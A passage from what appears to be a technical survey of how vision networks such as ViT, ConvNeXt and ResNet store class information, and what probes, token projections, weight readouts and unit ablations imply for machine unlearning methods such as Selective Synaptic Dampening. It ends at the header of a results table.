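The accuracy curve for "bloodhound" in iGPT had a roughness of 0.080 and rose almost steadily with depth. The curve for "pizza" in ConvNeXt, which Mahaut and Baroni chose as an extreme case, had a roughness of 0.395. Accuracy reached 100% early on, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then kept jumping back up. ViT and iGPT had the smoothest curves, while ConvNeXt had many more rough ones. Accuracy in ConvNeXt also peaked at different depths for different classes, which Mahaut and Baroni interpret as layers specialising in different subjects.

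If that is correct, the best layer to edit in ConvNeXt would differ from class to class. But the test sets were tiny. Mahaut and Baroni trained the probes on the ImageNet validation set and tested them on a held-out tenth of it. With 50 images per class in the full set, that leaves about five test images of pizza, so a single image changes the share of pizzas detected by 20 percentage points. Noise of this size affects all four networks, so it does not easily explain why ConvNeXt's results were rougher than ViT's. It is a bigger problem for the claim about specialised layers, because several layers may come close to the best score, and chance then decides which of them is the peak.

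Probes trained on all classes at once gave much smoother curves for ConvNeXt on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100. Averaging over many classes cancels noise, but it also cancels real jumps that occur at different layers, so the smoother curves don't show whether the jumps in single-class curves are real. There is stronger evidence that the features change irregularly across layers, because information imbalance was measured on thousands of images. It is uncertain how much of that irregularity carries over to single classes.

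### Early transformer layers can lose class information

Even if a transformer's layers change smoothly with depth, they may change a great deal during training. Fröhlich and colleagues trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs and fitted probes to layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 every ten epochs. Probe accuracy rose at all five depths at first, then kept rising in the later layers but fell in the early ones. The same pattern appeared in versions with four and eight layers, and in a 12-layer version trained on Tiny ImageNet.

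The decline occurs over training time rather than from one layer to the next, so a transformer's early layers may hold less linearly readable class information after longer training than they did earlier. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest a link with attention, because Raghu and colleagues had found that a transformer's early layers attend both locally and globally, while later ones attend mostly globally.

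In the ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose and then levelled off at every stage. Fröhlich and colleagues treat this as a difference between architectures, but they trained the ResNet for only 71 epochs, with a different optimiser and batch size from the transformer's. The transformer had also come close to 100% accuracy on its training images. Ruling out training length as the cause would require training the ResNet for much longer.

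If further training alone can lower probe accuracy in the early layers of a transformer, then lower accuracy there after unlearning, compared with the original network, is not necessarily due to the forget loss. A control network trained for the same number of extra steps without the forget loss would show how much accuracy drops from further training alone.

### From colours to objects

Probe scores do not show what kind of information the early layers contain. To study this, *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) named individual units in four vision transformers with the same 12-layer architecture. One had learned from labels. The others were DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

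Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units with CLIP-Dissect, which finds the images that activate a unit most strongly, out of about 113,000, and picks the word that best fits them from a list of 20,000 common English words. A separate CLIP model measures how well the words fit the images. The researchers kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer.

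Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. Early layers had fewer than a hundred distinct labels each, about half as many as layers near the output, because many units shared a label. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, for example, 19 units had the label "green". A ResNet-50 followed the same order, with more texture units in the middle layers.

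Transformers represent colours first, although their architecture doesn't force them to. This suggests that building complex categories takes several layers of processing.

This order fits the large overlap between classes that Tang and colleagues measured in the early stages of a ResNet-50. A unit for "green" responds to frogs, trees and lawns, so deleting it to remove one class would affect all of them. Colour can also help a network tell two classes apart. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that their ResNet-50 often confused maples with oaks, and that maples in CIFAR-100 tend to have red or yellow leaves while oaks are mostly green. They recoloured five images of each. The network then correctly labelled one maple that it had labelled an oak, and recolouring the oaks consistently lowered the probability of "oak". The network therefore recognises maples partly by general colour information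 that it also uses for many other classes.

The labels cover fewer than half the units, and a linear probe can recover information spread over many units even if no single unit has a clear label. So a layer without a unit for "maple" may still separate maples from oaks.

### Architecture and training objective

ViT and ConvNeXt have different architectures but the same training objective, while ViT, DINOv2 and iGPT are all transformers trained with different objectives. Comparing these models partly separates the effects of architecture and objective, although DINOv2 and iGPT are also three to four times larger than ViT and ConvNeXt.

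The training objective seems to determine what the late layers keep. Mahaut and Baroni sorted images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, and measured how often an image's ten nearest neighbours were in the same category. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% matched, compared with about 15% for random neighbours. The share then fell in the two classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A classifier can discard the background colour once it has recognised a dog, but that colour is still needed to predict the next pixel.

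Where a network holds class information also depends on its training objective. Mahaut and Baroni used labels from human annotators and found that neighbours became more alike in meaning with depth in every network except iGPT, where the similarity was low throughout and highest in the middle layers. Doimo likewise found that neighbours in iGPT were most often of the same class in the middle layers. A low probe score at the last layer of such a network would not show whether anyone had removed a class, because the class was already easier to read in earlier layers before any removal.

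The order in which concepts appear depends less on the training objective. Dorszewski and colleagues compared four transformers of the same architecture and size and found the same overall progression in all of them, with differences of degree. In the MAE, for example, textures accounted for almost half the labelled units in the middle layers.

Both factors may contribute to ConvNeXt's irregularity. Mahaut and Baroni also measured a ConvNeXt trained with a self-supervised method from the DINO family and another trained to reconstruct masked images. Both changed more smoothly from layer to layer than the supervised versions, though less smoothly than the transformers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the amount of training data also differed and the masked version has an extra normalisation step. Mahaut and Baroni measured these variants only with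 information imbalance, so it is unknown whether their probe curves for single classes are also smoother. The results at least show that the irregularity varies between convolutional networks, so one cannot assume that the ResNets used in most unlearning experiments share it.

### Reading the classes from the weights

All the readouts so far need images. Researchers also try to tell which classes a network was trained on from its weights alone. They train hundreds of networks on different sets of classes, then train a second model to predict the classes from one layer's weights, with each network as a single data point.

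Predicting a network's training classes from its weights works only if the networks have a common starting point. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained two groups of 500 small ResNets, each network on 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50. In one group, every network started from the same weights, which had been trained for one epoch on other classes. In the other, each network started from its own random weights. A linear classifier predicted the training classes with 84.4% accuracy in the first group and 50.2% in the second. Guessing would give 50% in either group.

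Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, applied a stronger readout to larger networks that other researchers had fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The task is to say for each of the 100 classes whether it was among the 50, so guessing again gives about 50%. If $X$ is the weight matrix of one layer, the readout computes

$$XU, \qquad X^\top V, \qquad XX^\top W, \qquad X^\top X Z,$$

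with learned matrices $U$, $V$, $W$ and $Z$, and passes the results to a small classifier. The first two products measure how the weights act along chosen directions. The other two measure how similar the layer's units are to one another, which can distinguish weight matrices that give the same $XU$.

At the best layer, accuracy was 92.2% for ResNet-101 and 92.3% for a supervised vision transformer. It was lower for the same transformer architecture when pretraining had used MAE (81.6%) or DINO (78.3%), so the starting weights matter as well as the architecture. Averages over groups of layers were as follows:

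| Network | Layers, from input to output | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Four groups | 54, 59, 81, 78 |
| Supervised ViT | Three groups | 62, 76, 81 |
| MAE | Three groups | 56, 64, 69 |
| DINO | Three groups | 57, 66, 66 |

The small drop at the end of ResNet-101 probably comes from how the layers were grouped. Heo and colleagues call the four groups stages, but their last group contains 43 layers, while the network's actual last stage has only ten. In another table they group the layers by the actual stages, and the averages are 56% for the first two stages combined, 79% for the third and 84% for the fourth. The paper's results for the transformers are inconsistent. The three transformers average 58, 69 and 72% in the table above, but 62, 73 and 64% in the other table, for what should be nearly the same groups. The early layers score lowest in both tables, but it is unclear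 whether accuracy rises or falls towards the end.

Heo and colleagues also compared types of layer within a block. In the transformers, accuracy tended to rise at the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes between tokens. The average gain over the preceding layer was 6.2 points in the supervised transformer, 3.8 in MAE and 2.7 in DINO. They conclude that value matrices are the main store of class information, but their results show only that the classes are easier to predict from these weights.

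What the readout detects is mostly the change that fine-tuning made. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, subtracted a reference matrix $W_*$ from each layer's weights before reading them:

$$\tilde\Delta = W - W_*.$$

$W_*$ started at the average weights of the training networks and was then adjusted to improve the predictions. Best-layer accuracy rose from 91.1% to 97.3% for ResNet-101 and from 92.4% to 96.5% for the supervised transformer. Subtracting the pretrained weights instead of $W_*$ gave nearly the same accuracies, 96.8% and 95.9%. All the networks share the pretrained weights, so those weights cannot distinguish one network's classes from another's.

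Low probe accuracy in early layers shows that fine-tuning on a class leaves few specific traces there, but the pretrained features in those layers may still be essential for recognising the class. The method also can't detect anything the network learned about the class in pretraining, because every network in the comparison learned it too.

The readout uses one layer at a time and does far better than guessing in much of the network, so traces of a fine-tuned class are present in many layers. Editing one layer would leave the traces in the others, and someone with the weights and a collection of related networks might still be able to tell that the class was in the training set.

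### What a good probe score leaves open

A class can be readable from features that the network does not use to recognise it. Fröhlich and colleagues give an example from early in training. They fitted some probes to the true labels $y$ and others to the labels $\tilde y$ that the network itself predicted, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(z, \tilde y),$$

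where $z$ is the probe's output, CE is cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ is 1 for true labels and 0 for predicted ones. Early on, probes fitted to the true labels did better than the ResNet-50 itself. Its features already separated classes that its own head still confused. Probes fitted to the predicted labels matched the network's accuracy at the last stage. By the end of training the gap between the two had closed there, but a probe on an earlier layer may still rely on directions that later layers ignore.

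Nor does a good score at some layer mean that the layer stores the class. After a transformer sublayer with output $f_\ell$, a probe with weight vector $v$ on the residual stream computes

$$v \cdot z_\ell = v \cdot z_{\ell-1} + v \cdot f_\ell.$$

If $f_\ell$ has no component along $v$, the probe scores exactly the same before and after the sublayer. All the information came from earlier in the network, so resetting that sublayer's weights would not lower the score at this point. Finding out which layers matter requires either separating their contributions, as a projection method for transformers does, or changing the layers and measuring the effect.

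A probe for one class may rely partly on features that the network also uses for other classes. At the second stage of Fröhlich and colleagues' ResNet-50, probes often labelled flatfish as men, but not men as flatfish. Many of the flatfish photographs in CIFAR-100 show an angler holding the fish. A network that has never trained on flatfish would still need to recognise men, so a probe could partly separate these photographs from pictures of tractors just by detecting the man.

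## How a vision transformer builds up a class, block by block

Researchers can read class information from a vision transformer more directly than with a trained probe, because every token at every depth is a vector of the same length as the classification head's input. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applies the head's weights to all these tokens without further training.

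### Reading a token with the head's weights

Vilas and colleagues call each transformer layer, with its attention and MLP sublayers, a block. If $x_i^b$ is the vector of token $i$ after block $b$, and $W$ is the head's weight matrix, the projection is

$$p_i^b = W x_i^b,$$

which gives one score per class, as if token $i$ were the class token at the end of the network. To summarise the scores, they sort them from high to low and look up the position of the correct class $c$, counting from 0. With $K$ classes, the token's class identifiability is

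$$r_i^b = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{position}(c)}{K}.$$

If the correct class comes third out of 1,000, its position is 2 and the score is 0.998. High scores are easy to get, since a token still scores 0.95 with 50 wrong classes ahead of the correct one. The share of image tokens that score exactly 1, meaning that the correct class comes first, is more informative.

Vilas and colleagues measured this share in seven networks, using five images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. The first three networks differ in patch size and depth. MIIL was pretrained on cleaner labels, CIFAR100 was fine-tuned on the dataset of that name, and Refinement has an extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes. GAP (global average pooling) averages its image tokens instead of using a class token.

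| Network | Last-block image tokens that rank the correct class first (%) | Images with at least one such token (%) | Network accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
| CIFAR100 | 90.35 | not reported | not reported |
| Refinement | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| GAP | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |

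Random guessing would give 0.1% with a thousand classes and 1% with a hundred, so most of the image tokens contain information about the class. Many images that the network misclassifies still have at least one token for which the correct class ranks first, although an image with dozens of tokens has dozens of chances for this to happen.

In a standard ViT, these last-block image tokens don't affect the prediction, because the classification head takes only the class token as input. The training loss therefore doesn't act on them, and their high scores are a by-product of weights that training adjusted for other purposes. But average identifiability rose from block to block in all seven networks, so class information also builds up in the image tokens of earlier blocks, where the class token can still use it.

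### Image tokens get the class from one another

Vilas and colleagues tested how class information gets into the image tokens of ViT-B/32 by removing attention between tokens. When they set all attention from each image token to the other image tokens to zero, the share of image tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the level of chance. When they removed attention from the image tokens to the class token instead, the share did not change. So in this network, the image tokens get class information through attention to one another, not from the class token.

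The first cut removes most of what attention normally adds to a token in every block, so some of the drop may come from general disruption rather than from missing information about the class. The second result is harder to explain by disruption, because the network kept working and the class information was still there.

Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines in ImageNet-S to separate tokens on the object from tokens on the background. The class appeared earlier in the object tokens, but by the last block it also ranked first in 56.24% of background tokens, compared with 71.91% of object tokens. When they deleted the background tokens from the input, the share for object tokens fell to 44.70%. When they deleted the object tokens instead, the share for background tokens fell to 38.68%, still hundreds of times the chance level.

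They conclude that the head's class weights include typical surroundings, such as water for "ship". That is plausible, but the deletion leaves a hole shaped like the object. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the network might in principle use the outline. Deleting a random region of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What each sublayer writes

Vilas and colleagues describe both kinds of sublayer as key-value memories, an idea from research on language models. In an MLP sublayer, each hidden unit $j$ has a key $k_j$, its input weights, and a value $v_j$, its output weights. Leaving out biases, the output for a token $x$ is

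$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{GELU}(x\cdot k_j)\, v_j,$$

where GELU is a nonlinearity that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and nearly blocks large negative ones. The key tests for a pattern in the token, and the value is what the unit adds when the pattern is there. If $w_c$ is the head's row for class $c$, unit $j$ changes that class's score by $\mathrm{GELU}(x\cdot k_j)\,(w_c\cdot v_j)$. With $x\cdot k_j = 3$ and $w_c\cdot v_j = 0.5$, it adds about 1.5.

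In an attention sublayer, the keys respond to patterns in other tokens as well. For token $t$, the coefficient of value $v_j$ in one attention head is

$$m_{tj} = \sum_i a_{ti}\,(x_i\cdot k_j),$$

where $a_{ti}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$. (These $k_j$ are columns of what transformer papers usually call the value matrix.) A spider's leg in one patch can therefore add evidence for "spider" to a patch that shows only a leaf.

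The value vectors are fixed weights, so one can compare them with the head's rows without any images. Vilas and colleagues recorded the closest match for each class in each sublayer. Matches in the deeper blocks were closer than those in an untrained network, and the closest were in MLP sublayers. Many value vectors matched a group of related classes. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, the closest classes to one value vector were wolf spiders, garden spiders, barn spiders, harvestmen and spider webs, and the closest to another were rackets and four kinds of ball.

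A test with images measured how often a token's five most active keys led to a value with the correct class among its top five classes. In the early blocks, this happened more often in attention than in MLP sublayers. The MLP rate peaked just before the last block, and the attention rate peaked in the last block, usually at a higher level. Attention therefore starts writing class updates earlier and into more tokens, but its updates are weaker than those the MLPs write near the end. The rates in those late MLPs were higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, which suggests that the updates affect the prediction but does not prove it.

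They also counted, for each sublayer, the tokens for which the output had a higher correct-class score than the input. The MLPs were below chance on this measure except near the end of the network. Because the network adds each sublayer's output to its input, an MLP output with a small positive score still raises the total, so a count below chance does not mean that the early MLPs lower the correct-class score.

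The architecture explains the late MLP peak. The MLP in the last block comes after the last attention step, so its updates to image tokens cannot reach the class token. The MLP one block earlier is the last one that can affect the class token through image tokens.

GAP averages its image tokens after the final block, so its last MLP does affect the prediction, and the MLPs' influence on the residual stream was greatest in that block. GAP also showed little sign of key-value pairs for single classes, and Vilas and colleagues suggest that it spreads each class over many value vectors. Its share was low, at 52.09%, even though its image tokens go to the head. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that in such networks the class weights can be applied to each token directly, since the score of an average is the average of the scores. But only the average has to favour the right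 class. If three tokens score 5, 1 and 1 for "cat", 0, 2 and 0 for "dog" and 0, 0 and 2 for "frog", the average favours "cat" but only one token does. Averaging would also explain why GAP had the most images with at least one correct token.

Two later studies partly support this division of labour. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, copied the outputs of single sublayers from a model's run on a video of a bowling strike into its run on a video of a gutter ball. MLP outputs restored more of the difference between the two runs than attention outputs did, but the experiment used just one pair of videos. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a stand-in for the MLPs of two CLIP transformers. It splits each MLP's output into terms from that layer and the layers before it. In image tokens most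 of the output came from the layer's own term, while the class token drew on many layers. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 terms recovered the original accuracy, and dropping the most important one lowered it substantially. By this measure, the class token's information is concentrated in a few layers.

### Networks where the projection misleads

The projection relies on image tokens representing classes in the same way as the class token, which nothing in training enforces. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this assumption on dozens of pretrained networks by checking whether the correct class scored higher, on average, in the object's patches than in the background. It did in about 98% of images for standard ViTs, including the types that Vilas and colleagues used. In some other classifiers, the background usually scored higher. The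 object's patches scored higher in only 1.4% of images for DeiT-S, a small transformer trained on ImageNet alone, and in 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours flat regions of the loss. Both networks still classified more than 90% of the images correctly. CLIP and similar models have no class head, so their patches must be compared with the embedding of a caption. For these models, the figure was between 1.5% and 22.5%.

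Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model's accuracy doesn't determine whether the object's token scores higher than the background. They built a one-block transformer for a toy task and used a number $\alpha$ to scale what attention passes on. The model computes the same, optimal class scores for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$. But the object's token scores higher than the background on average when $\alpha$ is positive, and lower when $\alpha$ is negative. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for all these solutions.

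A high projected score is good evidence that a token carries the class, but a token with a low score may still carry it along other directions, or along the same direction with the opposite sign. In DeiT-S, the image tokens on the object score low even before any class is removed, so low scores in an unlearning audit would not show that the removal had worked.

### Copies in self-supervised networks

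DINOv2 learns without labels, so its classification head is trained afterwards on the finished features. Schaffer and colleagues found the usual pattern in the small and base versions (97% and 94% of images) but not in the large one (64%), where it also differed between animals and other objects. A trained classifier is a safer way to look for class information here. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, giving each classifier only one token per image. They treated the 2% of image tokens with the largest norms as a separate group, because in large transformers such tokens tend to be in plain background areas and carry information about the whole image.

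| Network | Training | Class token (%) | Ordinary image token (%) | High-norm image token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | Self-distillation | 74.81 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| DINOv2-G | Self-distillation | 81.56 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| OpenCLIP-B | Images and captions | 75.77 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| DeiT3-M | Class labels | 81.08 | 69.18 | 78.96 |

In all four networks, a single ordinary image token, picked at random, was enough to identify the correct class out of a thousand at least half the time. So copies of the class are not found only in networks trained with labels.

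The high-norm copies seem to arise differently from those in ViT-B/32. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, followed the tokens of a large DINOv2 through its blocks on 100 photographs. Around block 15, the affected background tokens directed up to 40% of their attention to the class token. Their norms rose sharply a few blocks later, and the class token began to attend strongly to them only after that. When Ma and colleagues blocked all attention from image tokens to the class token, the average norm of the affected tokens fell from 523 to 124.

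Vilas and colleagues had made the same cut in ViT-B/32 and found no effect. The two results are compatible, because one team measured the rank of the correct class and the other measured norms, and their networks differed in size and training. But they mean that how class information reaches the background has to be checked for each network.

### Decodable information and used information

Class information is decodable if some classifier can read it from a token, and used if changing it would change the network's prediction. Vilas and colleagues tested whether probes can distinguish used information from information that is only decodable. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten images per class, and then deleted tokens from the input in order of their probe scores. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens first should reduce accuracy most if those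 are the tokens the network relies on. In the inner layers, the probes often decoded the class better than the projection did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens the network relied on.

For comparison, they ranked tokens by a score that does build on the projection. At each block they projected the class token, computed the loss $\ell^b$ for the correct class, and measured how fast this loss would fall if the class token gave more attention to image token $i$:

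$$s_i = -\sum_b \frac{\partial \ell^b}{\partial a_i^b}.$$

This ranking worked well. Deleting up to 60% of the tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy. Averaged over the whole deletion process, accuracy was about 84% when the lowest-scoring tokens were deleted first and 41% when the highest-scoring were deleted first.

However, the comparison is uneven because the gradient score measures a token's effect on the class token, while the probe score measures only what the token contains. The experiment shows that probes are a poor guide to importance, but not that identifiability, which also measures content, is a better one.

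Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested more directly whether a model uses the information in a token. They used activation patching, copying a token's vector from a run on one image into a run on another and checking whether the prediction changed. Their ViT-B/32 counted black shapes on a plain background. In the middle layers, copying the token of a shape present in both images could switch the count to that of the source image, although probes could read the count from such tokens only weakly. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying the tokens changed nothing. Probes on the class token also passed 90% in the middle layers, well before the layers where copying it had any effect. Counting shapes is much simpler than recognising a thousand classes, and the result for the final image tokens partly follows from the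 architecture. The middle-layer result for image tokens does not, and it is more worrying for unlearning because tokens with weak probe scores had a strong effect on the output.

The same gap appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe and found that removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of the problem to sampling noise, which makes even unused directions correlate slightly with the target. An unregularised probe can exploit that correlation.

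One remedy is to decode what a token contributes to other tokens instead of decoding the token itself. Attention sums a separate term from each token, and *TraceCLIP* (2026) decodes the term that each image patch adds to the class token of a CLIP model. By this measure, a patch would contribute nothing if the class token didn't attend to it, even if the patch's class were perfectly readable.

### Copies and local edits

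Vilas and colleagues did not edit any weights, so what follows about removing a class is inferred from their results. Several blocks write a class into many tokens, so an edit at one site may leave the other copies in place. In ViT-B/32, changing only how the class token forms would probably leave the copies in the image tokens, because they do not depend on the class token.

Every token in a block passes through the same weights, so changing one MLP value vector changes its contribution to all of them. The evidence added by other units and other blocks remains. The value vector for spiders is shared by at least four kinds of arachnid, so deleting it to remove one of them would also weaken the rest.

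A forgetting loss computed from a standard ViT's outputs produces no gradient for the last block's image tokens. The copies of class information in those tokens therefore change only as a side effect of changes made for the class token.

Fine-tuning can also change the depth at which a class appears. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) projected the class token of a ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning on blurred photographs. After fine-tuning, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer on blurred images. If unlearning by fine-tuning has similar effects, a search for leftover copies of a class must cover more than the blocks where the class was strongest in the original network.

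## Damping or deleting units and channels

Researchers find out which parts of a network a class depends on by deleting parts, or shrinking their weights, and measuring how much accuracy each class loses. Several unlearning methods remove a class by finding the parts that matter most to it and weakening them. How well this can work depends on how the network divides its classes among its parts.

### Units, directions and shared parts

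A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. If each class had its own units, removing a class would be easy, because deleting its units would not affect the other classes.

A class may instead correspond to a direction that mixes several units. Suppose two units in a transformer have the values (1, 1) for cats and (1, −1) for dogs. Deleting the first unit leaves the two classes as far apart as before, and deleting the second makes them identical. Neither edit weakens only the cats' signal, but subtracting each vector's component along (1, 1) does, because it moves cats to (0, 0) and leaves dogs unchanged. Removing the class locally would then require editing weights along that direction, as a separate family of methods does.

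Classes may also consist of parts, some of which several classes share. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for such parts. Put a layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per image and one column per unit. In most convolutional networks the nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, so $A$ has no negative entries. The method approximates it by a product of two matrices that have none either:

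$$A \approx UW.$$

Each row of $W$ describes one part as a pattern over the units, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every part in one image. (This $W$ has nothing to do with the head's weights.) Take two cats, two dogs and three units, with fur, cat ears and dog muzzles as the parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3&0\\4&4&0\\2&1&2\\4&2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\2&1&0\\1&0&1\\2&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

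The first two rows of $A$ are the cats. The second unit responds to both fur and cat ears, so deleting it also removes some of the evidence for the dogs' fur. Deleting the ear part instead changes the first cat from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and leaves both dogs unchanged. But a probe could still pick out the cats by their lack of a muzzle, since the third unit is 0 for cats and 2 for dogs. Deleting the fur part as well would remove more of the cats' representation, but also some of the dogs'.

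The factorisation is not unique. In this example, the units could also be the parts, with $U = A$ and $W$ the identity matrix. A close fit therefore does not prove that the network uses these parts, and researchers have to delete the parts to find out.

Sparse autoencoders extend the idea to layers with negative values, such as a vision transformer's residual stream. They approximate a token's vector $h$ by

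$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0,$$

usually with many more directions $d_j$ than there are units, but with only a few nonzero amounts $f_j$ for any one token. Deleting feature $j$ means subtracting $f_j d_j$ wherever the feature is active. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, cite SAeUron, a 2025 method that removes concepts from image generators by deleting such features. A feature that several classes share poses the same problem as a shared unit.

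### Deleting the units a class needs most

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They deleted units from its last convolutional layer by setting their outputs to zero, without any retraining. For each class they ranked the 512 units by how much accuracy the class lost when they deleted that unit alone. They then deleted whole groups and tested whether the network could still tell the class from all the others, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%. The results for ski resorts were:

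| Units deleted | Ski resort against the rest (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Deleting the 20 units most important to each class, or 4% of one layer's units, reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, leaving the network nearly unable to identify it.

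The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which many other scenes also contain. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but that is an average over 365 classes, so the losses add up to about 255 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so the other classes lost the rest, perhaps less than half a point each, or perhaps much more in a few snowy scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that units that mattered to many classes were easier to interpret than units important to only one.

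In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), single units matched human concepts better than random directions in the same feature space did, although the random directions carry the same information. Units are therefore a sensible place to look for concepts such as "snow", but these concepts are not classes.

Ari Morcos and colleagues had come to a different view of single units in 2018. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

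$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. When they deleted units, the selective ones mattered no more to overall accuracy than the others.

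Matthew Leavitt and Morcos followed this up in 2020 by adding a term to the training loss that lowers or raises selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered test accuracy by about 2 points. Raising selectivity also lowered accuracy.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) disputes the conclusion that selective units are unimportant. Deleting one unit from a scene classifier lowered accuracy by more than 10% for some classes, including bedrooms and youth hostels, which the network recognises partly by their beds. The two findings are compatible, because losing 10 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. Leavitt and Morcos's result is a bigger problem for local removal, because if a network with almost no selective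 units classifies nearly as well, it must combine units that each respond to many classes.

More recent work on vision transformers has mostly labelled units without deleting them. In the late layers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, most labels belonged to only one or two units, but most units had no reliable label, so deleting the labelled units might not be enough to remove a class. Fine-tuning on bird species or blood cells tended to reduce the number of distinct labels and shift them towards the new task, so a list of a class's units may be out of date after further training.

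### Damping weights by their Fisher importance

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, works on individual weights instead of whole units. It measures the importance of weight $\theta_i$ for a dataset $D$ by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

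The value is large if a small change in the weight strongly affects the probability of the correct label. Foster and colleagues reason that setting every weight with nonzero importance for the forget set to zero would wreck the network, because most of those weights matter to the retain set too. SSD therefore compares the forget set $D_f$ with the whole training set $D$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\, 1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D),\\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

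The threshold $\alpha$ sets how specific to the forget set a weight must be before SSD shrinks it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. With these settings, a weight that is 20 times as important for the forget set as for the whole set shrinks to 5% of its value. Every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, which is close to deleting it.

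SSD uses the whole training set as the comparison, so it can compute that set's importances once and reuse them for every request. But the whole set includes the forget class. If that class makes up a share $p$ of the images, a parameter's importance on the whole set, $F_i(D)$, is at least $p$ times its importance on the forget class, $F_i(D_f)$, so the importance ratio cannot exceed $1/p$. The limit is 100 for one class of CIFAR-100 but only 10 for one class of CIFAR-10, where a threshold of 10 would select no parameters. Foster and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming a small forget set, and on CIFAR-10 they removed only random images.

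To remove rockets from CIFAR-100, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights. These must lie mostly in the backbone, because the head has less than 0.5% of the weights in a ResNet-18 and even less in the vision transformer. Accuracies and membership inference scores, which here give the share of forget images that an attack identifies as training data, were as follows:

| Network | Version | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Membership inference (%) |
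|---|---|---|---|---|
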